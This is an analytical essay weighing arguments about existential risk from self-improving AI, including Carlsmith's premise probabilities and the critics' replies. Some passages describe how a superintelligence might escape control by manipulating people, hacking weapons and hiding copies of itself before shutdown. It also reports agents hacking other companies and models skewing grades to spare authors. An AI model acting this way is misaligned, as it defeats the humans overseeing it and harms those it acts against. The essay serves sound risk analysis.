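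Mitchell's supporters would do better to appeal to training instead of intelligence. Developers train today's chatbots on human writing and reward them for behaving well, so a superintelligence descended from them might care about people because its makers trained it to. Instrumental convergence would help, since an AI that cared about people would have a reason to build successors that did too. But the original training has to succeed. Conitzer writes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in just the last two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them.

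Someone who is partly confident in Mitchell's reply should lower their estimate of the risk proportionally. For example, someone who would otherwise put the probability of disaster at 20 per cent, but thinks there is an even chance that any superintelligence would share our values enough to be safe, should put it at 10 per cent. Häggström reasons in the same way about objective morality, and arrives at a probability of around 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe in the next 100 years.

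### Human frailty

Other critics locate the danger in people. They expect the worst outcomes to come from developers who are careless, users who are malicious or gullible, and regulators who lack foresight. Swoboda and colleagues collected such remarks from the media and reconstructed the argument behind them, without attributing the whole of it to any one critic:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
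2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about general AI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues find premises 1 and 5 doubtful. They challenge premise 1 by imagining researchers who each act reasonably but whose separate discoveries are dangerous in combination. AI systems that help with research could also make some of the harmful decisions themselves. A critic can answer that failing to foresee the combination, or delegating too much to AI, is a human frailty. But by that standard, every harm from any technology results from human frailty, and the premise is no longer informative.

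Premise 5 fails for a more practical reason. People may have to study the scenarios that the critic wants to set aside before they can know which frailties matter most. For example, a company can't judge whether it is delegating too much research to AI without some idea of what might go wrong.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be about how to spend money. Most air accidents involve human error, but the passengers still die. Someone who carelessly builds an AI that escapes control has shown human frailty and has also made premise 5 of the argument for risk come true. The critics are right that better institutions and more careful developers would make disaster less likely, and most defenders of the argument want those things too. (Swoboda and colleagues also assess the complaint that talk of AI risk distracts from present harms, which doesn't dispute any of the premises.)

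### Points of intervention

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is straightforward: "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues treat this as the shortest form of a common argument, which they reconstruct in three steps:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it became a threat.
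3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

They conclude that people can prevent the disaster. Blake Richards and three co-authors made the case at greater length in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as we need plants to produce our oxygen, so it would want to preserve us.

Swoboda and colleagues don't expect the later checkpoints to work. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Their argument follows fairly naturally from the definition of superintelligence, but they may be too confident. Faster thinking alone wouldn't build power stations, and a machine that depended on human workers would be vulnerable until it had robots to replace them.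 The need for physical infrastructure could therefore give people time to respond, but only if they realised what was happening and agreed to act.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising. To use it, people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and those who could build it have to cooperate, neither of which is certain. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023. One refusal is weak evidence about what companies would do if the danger were clearer, but critics who rely on this checkpoint need some reason to think that people would use it.

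Self-improvement would affect the checkpoints mainly by shortening the time between them. Suppose there are ten recognisable stages between today's AI and superintelligence, and governments need six months to notice a problem and respond. If each stage lasts a year, they can respond to every stage before the next begins, but if each lasts a month, AI will have advanced six stages by the time they respond to the first. LeCun's claim that AI can only advance gradually would, if true, support the argument from checkpoints, but believers in an intelligence explosion deny that claim.

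Having a human approve each step of self-improvement might not be enough. Conitzer compares the human's position to that of a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to such simple programs in familiar work, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that recommends its still more capable successor.

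However, before rapid self-improvement could start, people would still decide whether to let AI run the research, and with how much computing power. Ord lists rules they could set in advance, including limits on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Some think there is little time left to do this. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Mowshowitz himself thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return in 2027, but considers it a realistic possibility.

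### Noah Smith on steady progress

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, agrees that AI may be dangerous but doubts it matters much whether AI improves itself explosively. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Liron Shapira, he explained why he had sharply raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

In November 2026, Smith argued that slowing down can't prevent an intelligence explosion. If AI will start one once it reaches a certain level, halving the pace of progress only delays that moment, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith thinks a halt is impossible, largely because each country or company would fear that a competitor would go ahead, as Vernor Vinge argued in 1993.

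His second point is that steady progress would have much the same result. In about three years, AI went from struggling with simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. At the present rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years, even without an explosion.

If the explosion would otherwise begin in two years, a two-year delay doubles the time left to prepare. That might still be too short, depending on how much safety research remains. There are also options besides slowing or halting all AI progress. For example, a government could restrict the use of AI to build its successors while allowing companies to go on selling the models they have. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, and Vinge's point about competition applies to it too, but Smith would have to show that it is as hopeless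 as a complete halt.

Smith's second point conflicts with his view of safety research. He accepts that this research might catch up if progress were steady and people slowed it down, but thinks an explosion would leave the research behind immediately. If so, an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, even if both led to equally capable machines.

Ord gives four reasons why self-improvement might add danger:

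- It would probably speed up the growth of AI's capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation within companies or society's ability to respond.
- One AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.
- Capabilities would increase more from one release to the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.
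- The leading AI would be further ahead of a rival only a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes all.

Most of these reasons depend on speed. For instance, if progress were ten times as fast as today, a company's six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. The worry about corrupted successors depends instead on AI doing the research. It would apply even if research went no faster than before, as long as people could no longer check the work. Smith may be right that both routes end with superhuman machines, but Ord's reasons suggest that people would be less prepared after an intelligence explosion, and less sure of what the machines had inherited.

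Ord doesn't estimate how much danger each of these adds. Faster AI might also speed up safety research. In an earlier piece, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026), Smith wrote that machines smarter than we are had already arrived and that daily life had hardly changed. If greater intelligence takes years to affect the physical world, people might have more time to respond to an explosion than Ord's reasons suggest.

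### Risk without an explosion

AI could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Dung notes that an AI superior in a few strategically important fields might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could survive extremely powerful AI systems by aligning them, which means making them share human values. They doubt this partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they haven't shown that such systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Their dispute is about what powerful systems would do, and decades of ordinary research could produce such systems without an explosion.

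Other dangers don't require an AI with goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and deny only that superintelligence would be the cause.

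A critic who refutes premise 3 therefore refutes this argument for AI risk, but not every argument for it. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 30 per cent, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with an explosion and 10 per cent without one. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13 per cent. Proving that there will be no explosion lowers it to 10 per cent. With other numbers the proof could remove nearly all of the risk, but critics who want to dismiss AI risk altogether still have to address the danger without an explosion.

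If defenders of the self-improvement argument answer an objection to it by pointing to chemical weapons, they have changed the subject and should admit that the objection may have succeeded.

### Three levels of outcome

It is also unclear what risk premise 5 refers to. Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" almost interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for human extinction, although some philosophers also include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia.

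Conitzer encountered the same problem in his working group on the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One proposed condition was to fix weaknesses in computer security. Another was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for the world, and a third was some assurance that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. He thinks the proposals differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

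1. **A more powerful version of today's AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it rarely acts outside the digital world.
2. **AI that acts in the physical world.** It runs factories and robots, and perhaps launches space probes, but people can still understand its reasoning.
3. **AI that people can't understand.** It thinks about the world in ways so foreign to us that we couldn't give it useful feedback even if it asked. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or to Turkey.

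Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that self-improvement will lead to the second level but not the third. Anthropic seems to expect something milder. Conitzer points out that the company's *When AI builds itself* predicts no immediate change in how industry, society or markets work, because more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

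The replies to premise 5 are better at some levels than at others. Points of intervention are most plausible at the first level, where people still control factories and power stations and can understand what the AI is doing. At the third level, intervention would have to rely on something like Mitchell's view that the machine would care about our values, because nobody could check its plans. Estimates of risk are also hard to compare, because people may have different levels in mind. Two people might both put the risk at 10 per cent, one thinking of hackers shutting down banks and hospitals and the other of human extinction. Better computer security might satisfy the first person but do little to reassure the second.

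## Multiplying the probabilities of the steps

The argument for risk has five premises, and some critics object to the number of premises rather than to any one of them. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 17 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but such an estimate can go wrong in several ways, and a low total doesn't show which premise a critic doubts.

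### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith gave every step a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith relies less on recursive self-improvement than Good or Chalmers did, so his premises differ from the five above, but his argument has the same form. These were his figures in April 2021:

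| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
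| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his total was now over 10 per cent, without new figures for the separate premises.

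### The first premise and the rest

The distance reply disputes only premise 1. Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises multiply to 0.079, so the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is about 8 per cent if people can build the systems.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total risk | Risk if people can build the systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Premise 1 raised to 100% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
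| Premise 1 halved | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Premise 2 halved | 2.6% | 4.0% |

Halving the probability of premise 1 lowers the total as much as halving the probability of premise 2, but only the second change makes the systems look any less dangerous. The table also suggests that expecting the systems sooner wasn't Carlsmith's only reason for raising his total. Even certainty about premise 1 would have given less than 8 per cent, so he must also have raised the probability of a later premise, unless the rest of the increase came from dangers outside the six premises.

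Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the later steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he used a shorter version of the argument with three premises: people can build APS systems, safe ones are much harder to build, and unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. Swapping their figures for the first premise would lower Soares's result only to 59 per cent and raise Carlsmith's only to 6 per cent.

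Timing can still affect the later premises. The 2070 deadline applies to the whole argument, so systems that became possible in 2069 would have little time to cause a catastrophe. A later arrival might also give people longer to learn how to control them, and Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if general AI came after 2070. A critic who expects a long wait can therefore argue that the wait lowers the 8 per cent as well, but has to explain what people would do with the time.

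Some critics reach low totals without assuming that general AI is far off. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that in 2023 superforecasters gave his six premises median probabilities of 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent. They thought APS systems were more likely than he had, but they gave the whole argument a probability of 1 per cent, largely because they doubted that even very damaging AI would go on to disempower humanity. On a separate question, they gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if general AI exists by 2070. The later deadline may explain part of the difference.

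### Two opposite errors

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail could turn out false. Someone might doubt that an AI will cause a national blackout next year, but find it easier to believe that an AI will escape from a laboratory, blackmail an engineer and then cause that blackout. The longer story can't be more likely, because the blackout is part of it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Defenders of the argument for risk are vulnerable to it because they often explain the danger through scenarios. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good remedy. Carlsmith admitted that his own argument felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that he generally expects such visions of the future to be wrong.

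Multiplying can cause the opposite error, which Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation. People estimate the later steps without fully accounting for the earlier ones having come true. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

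Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by Nate Silver. Van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. But a candidate who had survived five stages would probably be strong enough to survive the sixth. This objection would hold even if Trump had lost, and his victory doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

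A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard to control, each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who considers any step by itself will correctly give it 50 per cent. But once step 1 has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other steps more likely:

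| Step | Considered by itself | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 6% | 33% |

The true probability is more than five times the naive one. Both calculations correctly multiply four numbers, but the naive one uses the wrong numbers.

Carlsmith did state each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, though he acknowledged that people find this hard to imagine properly. The superforecasters may have had the same difficulty. Multiplying their six medians gives 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the overall probability they gave. But this isn't clear evidence of the fallacy, because the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product need not match anyone's view.

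The number of steps is also partly the writer's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith but adds the separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Adding a step should lower the total only if the earlier estimates had overlooked a way for the argument to fail. Harms shows that dividing a risk into parts can also raise the estimate of it. Someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years gets a 63 per cent chance of disaster over the century.

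Using fewer premises doesn't reliably solve the problem, because one broad premise can cover several unstated steps that all have to happen. Carlsmith's three-premise version gives the same overall probability as his original, but he deliberately made his answers consistent, so their agreement only weakly supports either.

### Routes to disaster and routes to safety

Carlsmith treated his total as a minimum, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

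Soares thinks the other routes matter much more. He describes catastrophe as disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures would be enough to cause it. In his view, survival requires a long series of successes, including technical solutions, good decisions within AI companies and cooperation between countries. He has put the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes at over 90 per cent. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar point about a single step, arguing that an AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability.

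Critics can answer that there are many routes to safety too. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Harms quotes the figures:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10 per cent).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 per cent).
- Better methods succeed if ordinary training doesn't (70 per cent).
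- A near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60 per cent).
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 per cent).

Disaster requires all five to fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. Only the first item concerns whether the systems arrive, and if they do, the risk is still below 3 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog has therefore addressed what happens if they arrive, whether or not his figures are right. He doesn't find the result reassuring, and calls a 2.6 per cent chance of disaster insane.

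Harms replies that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an obedient superintelligence or gradually losing their influence to AI. Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk of misuse separately, at 8 per cent, three times his figure for misalignment. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition of risk from misaligned AI can lower the estimate simply by moving some dangers into another category. The five safeguards could also fail together. If ordinary training doesn't make AI safe, the problem is probably hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Bentham's Bulldog says he allowed for this, but Harms thinks he didn't do so enough.

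The same problem affects Soares's argument. If the four steps in the example were things that had to go right, someone who multiplied their separate chances would put survival at 6 per cent when it was really 33 per cent. Soares accepts that the successes are correlated, because they all depend on how competently humanity acts. He says that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. His pessimism therefore depends less on the number of obstacles than on his judgement of humanity's competence. He supports that judgement with the US government's ban on private testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A critic could point to the vaccines that scientists and governments produced within a year.

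*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a long list of routes to disaster can also mislead. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 40 per cent. If the right figure for each was 1 per cent, the chance is only about 10 per cent. People's reluctance to use very small numbers inflates the combined probability here, just as it lowers it for a long chain of steps.

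Precautions against separate routes can also conflict. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to powerful models, which may prevent misuse but concentrate power in a few hands. Unlike a single total, an estimate for each route can help show whether such a measure would do more good than harm.

If disaster requires several conditions to hold, the failure of any one of them prevents it, so calling the risk conjunctive or disjunctive doesn't settle how large it is. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms and got a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* included the objection that an estimate of 5 per cent means being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen. Someone who considers 5 per cent suitably cautious should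 check that they also have enough evidence for that confidence.

### Grace's objections to particular steps

Katja Grace of AI Impacts takes an approach that is more informative than counting steps. She divides the case for risk into three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, their goals are likely to be bad for us, and such systems would then probably make the future bad. She looks for gaps in each claim and accepts that some of the gaps can be filled. Her objections would apply even if superhuman AI arrived next year.

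"Goal-directed" can mean different things. Instrumental convergence is most plausible for a machine that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal. But Grace thinks a system could reliably tidy a house through a huge number of learned reactions, without searching for new ways to achieve tidiness or trying to make itself more consistent. She sees commercial incentives both for and against building the more single-minded machine. A commenter replied that real houses are unpredictable (someone may be standing in the hallway, for example), so designers have reasons to want systems that can handle new situations. That is a good reason to expect flexible machines, but they could handle new situations without seeking control of everything.

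If this objection halved the probability of Carlsmith's premise 2, the risk from APS systems would fall from 8 to 4 per cent. It might also lower the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, since systems without a strong drive towards a goal would have less reason to seek power.

Grace also objects to premise 5 by comparing AI systems with corporations, which can do far more than any individual and whose goals don't fully match ours, but which people have mostly kept under control. Commenters answered that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part in something terrible or tell others about it, whereas copies of an AI might cooperate much more closely. The comparison shows that powerful systems with imperfect goals don't always take over, but it is weaker evidence about systems that don't need human employees.

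David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, gave premise 1 a probability of 75 per cent, higher than Carlsmith's own. But he gave 0.1 per cent to premise 3 and 0.5 per cent to premise 5, and his overall probability was about 0.00002 per cent. His later objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* support part of this scepticism, but they address other people's defences of the thesis, and a figure as low as 0.1 per cent requires strong evidence that the premise is false.

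### The same total for different reasons

Critics who give a number for each step make it easier to see which evidence should change their minds. Two other reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both put the total at about 2 per cent:

| Premise | Wallace | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems | 10% | 90% |
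| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 50% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 30% | 80% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 75% | 90% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | No figure | 70% |

Wallace and the engineer disagree about every premise for which both gave a figure. Most of Wallace's confidence comes from his view that APS systems are far off. If people could build them, his figures would imply a 17 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses power, while the engineer's would imply only a 2.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. News that a company had built an APS system should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the engineer.

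Wallace suspects that people will need to understand an AI's goals before they can build an APS system at all. If a company built one without that understanding, he would lose a reason for thinking that safe systems won't be much harder to build, and he might be more alarmed than the 17 per cent suggests. The engineer, who expects people to learn from smaller accidents before AI causes a very large one, would care more about evidence that companies were ignoring such accidents than about an earlier date.

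## Replies that leave the premises alone

Some critics of the argument for risk don't say which premise they think is false. They object that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms, that AI companies profit from it, that it resembles religion, or that the argument's supporters haven't offered enough evidence to deserve an answer. Some of these objections, if correct, are reasons to spend money differently or to trust certain people less, but they don't show that a self-improving AI would be any less dangerous.

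### Distraction

In her interview with *El País*, Melanie Mitchell added that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from problems that matter now. Swoboda and colleagues found the same complaint in a *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among others. They reconstructed the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps AI companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
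2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the worry and for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. AI companies that frightened the public would invite stricter regulation. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

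They add that attention isn't fixed, and cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. But they accept some competition between the two concerns. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data helps with discrimination but may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

This evidence refutes the claim that politicians ignore present harms. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they would have done more about those harms if no one had mentioned extinction, because nobody knows what Newsom would have signed in that case.

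This reply works better as a claim about priorities. A critic can accept every premise of the argument for risk and still be right that the money is better spent on other problems. Suppose that spending $10 million on safer hospital software would save 20 lives, and that spending it on research into controlling superintelligence would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, the research would save 8 lives on average, so the hospitals should get the money. If the research lowered the chance by three in a billion, it would save 24 lives on average and should get the money instead.

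But the critic needs to estimate what the research would achieve, and showing that present harms are serious doesn't do that. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, complains about people who say that the real danger is something other than superintelligence, when both could be dangerous. The two causes also compete with work to make AI more capable, and companies spend far more on that work than anyone spends on either cause.

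### Motives

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* describes frightening talk about AI as part of OpenAI's marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The theory is plausible, but it matters only if we have to take the speaker's word.

A person's motive for making an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. Good's reasoning about machines that design machines would be no better or worse if he had owned shares in a computer company. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause in 2023. That is a reason to look for examples their paper might have left out, but anyone can check its reasoning.

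Motive does matter when we rely on testimony. The more likely a speaker would be to make an announcement if it were false, the less it should change our minds. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a company's new model can do a researcher's job. If the company would announce this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent when it was false, the announcement should raise the reader's confidence only to 60 per cent. If the company would announce it only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the reader's confidence should rise to 90 per cent.

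Much of the evidence about AI research inside companies is testimony that outsiders can't check, including Anthropic's ratings of Claude's work and the redacted parts of METR's study. Investors reward a company for appearing to be ahead, which is a reason to discount such claims somewhat.

The companies also have reasons to understate danger. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that OpenAI's agents began hacking other companies in July 2026 and that OpenAI only partly admitted it at the end of the month. In August, an outside investigation by METR showed that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. The three have an interest in making the incident look bad, but METR published its investigation, so readers don't have to rely on their account. If fear were simply good marketing, OpenAI would have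 had no reason to play the incident down. A specific break-in suggests that a company has lost control of its product, even if talk of a vague future danger may make the product look impressive.

A company's claims therefore deserve more weight when they go against its interests, or when outsiders with access to the data confirm them. Someone who distrusts all of this testimony has to set aside most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but can still accept Good's or Chalmers's argument, since neither depends on the testimony.

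### Religion and prophecy

An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats predictions of an AI apocalypse as the latest version of an old story about destruction and redemption. It concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than for policy. Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, says the quarrel between people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it is like a religious schism.

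Warnings about AI do resemble religious prophecy, in which a chosen few understand what is coming and the future holds either paradise or ruin. But a true warning about a very powerful technology would probably sound like this too. Nor does appearing in fiction make a technology impossible. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and they existed by 1945.

The objection is more useful as a point about track records. People have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, which is a reason to start out sceptical of the next prediction. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, David Shariatmadari (2025) mentions Malthus's forecast of overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own past claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that we all have a motive to disbelieve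 this particular warning.

A record of failed predictions of disaster can mislead. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was foolish. And no one would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of such predictions will contain only failures. Defenders shouldn't rely too heavily on this point, though, because it would equally excuse everyone who has wrongly predicted extinction. Yudkowsky's failed date is a fair reason to distrust his confidence, and especially his dates, but it doesn't identify a false premise.

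Some critics object to the people giving the warning. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* mentions that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired the head of Alameda Research, the company behind a multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency collapse. This is about one of his readers and has no bearing on machines. *触媒としての人工知能* (yomoyomo, 2026) reports researcher Rumman Chowdhury's view that many people who fear extinction are white men who have never suffered from structural inequality. If she is right, that might explain why they neglect other harms, which is relevant to setting priorities, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

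yomoyomo also summarises a review in *The Atlantic* by the science writer Adam Becker, who thinks that people who imagine an AI seizing power and resources are projecting the desires of billionaires onto it. This may well be where the picture came from. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on greed, since it is supposed to hold for almost any goal. Becker's comparison might even support the worry. Companies train AI systems partly to make money, and systems trained for that purpose could acquire some of the habits he dislikes in their owners.

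### Burden of proof

The most serious of these replies is that nobody has to rebut such an extraordinary claim until it has strong support. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that they offer thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of the extraordinary evidence they need.

There is a good practical reason for a rule that ignores speculative dangers. Alexander lists other claims that would change everything if true: falling sperm counts might leave people unable to conceive naturally within about 20 years, insects might die out and take the food chain with them, or collapsing birth rates might threaten civilisation. Supporters of each can say that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that they are wrong. Few people have time to study every case, and a society that reorganised itself for each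 one would do enormous damage. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But the rule, though it saves a lot of effort, occasionally fails badly. Alexander remembers that in early 2020 the media kept calling a COVID pandemic "speculative" until it arrived.

More confident claims need stronger evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Raising that to 1 per cent takes evidence about 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Reaching 10 per cent takes evidence 111 times as likely, and reaching 95 per cent about 19,000 times. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose confidence Alexander puts at roughly 95 to 99 per cent, therefore need far stronger evidence than someone who sees a 10 per cent risk. A critic who has answered them hasn't necessarily answered someone who holds the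 more cautious view.

The choice of starting point also needs defending. The same event could be described as "humanity will soon go extinct," which sounds extraordinary, or as an instance of "a more capable species often displaces a less capable one," which sounds familiar. A critic who is sure that superintelligence would be harmless is also making a strong claim. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected to an "asymmetric burden of proof" in how that post treats forecasts, and the objection is fair whenever only one side has to justify its confidence.

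Defenders often answer that high stakes shift the burden to the critic. The stakes don't make a disaster any more likely, but they do change how likely it has to be before precautions make sense. Let p be the probability of the disaster, r the share of that probability that a precaution removes, L the loss and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C.

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution halves the risk, then it is worth taking only if p, the probability of the loss, exceeds 0.2 per cent. If the precaution costs ten times as much, p has to exceed 2 per cent. Rules that make companies report incidents cost much less than a worldwide ban on AI research, so a much smaller risk can justify them. Arguing only for a small risk doesn't justify the ban, but the reporting rules may still be worthwhile even if critics are right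 to reject the ban.

Some critics also ask for evidence that no one could safely collect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks empirical support. Nobody can test what a superintelligence would do without building one, but researchers can test some of the assumptions on weaker systems. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, and then describes an Anthropic experiment that might count against this objection, in which models graded transcripts. They gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, but only 3 per cent of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models may have wanted to spare the author, or they may have been imitating what a kind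 person would do. Either way, experiments like this are a better way to settle the question than arguing about which side has the burden of proof.

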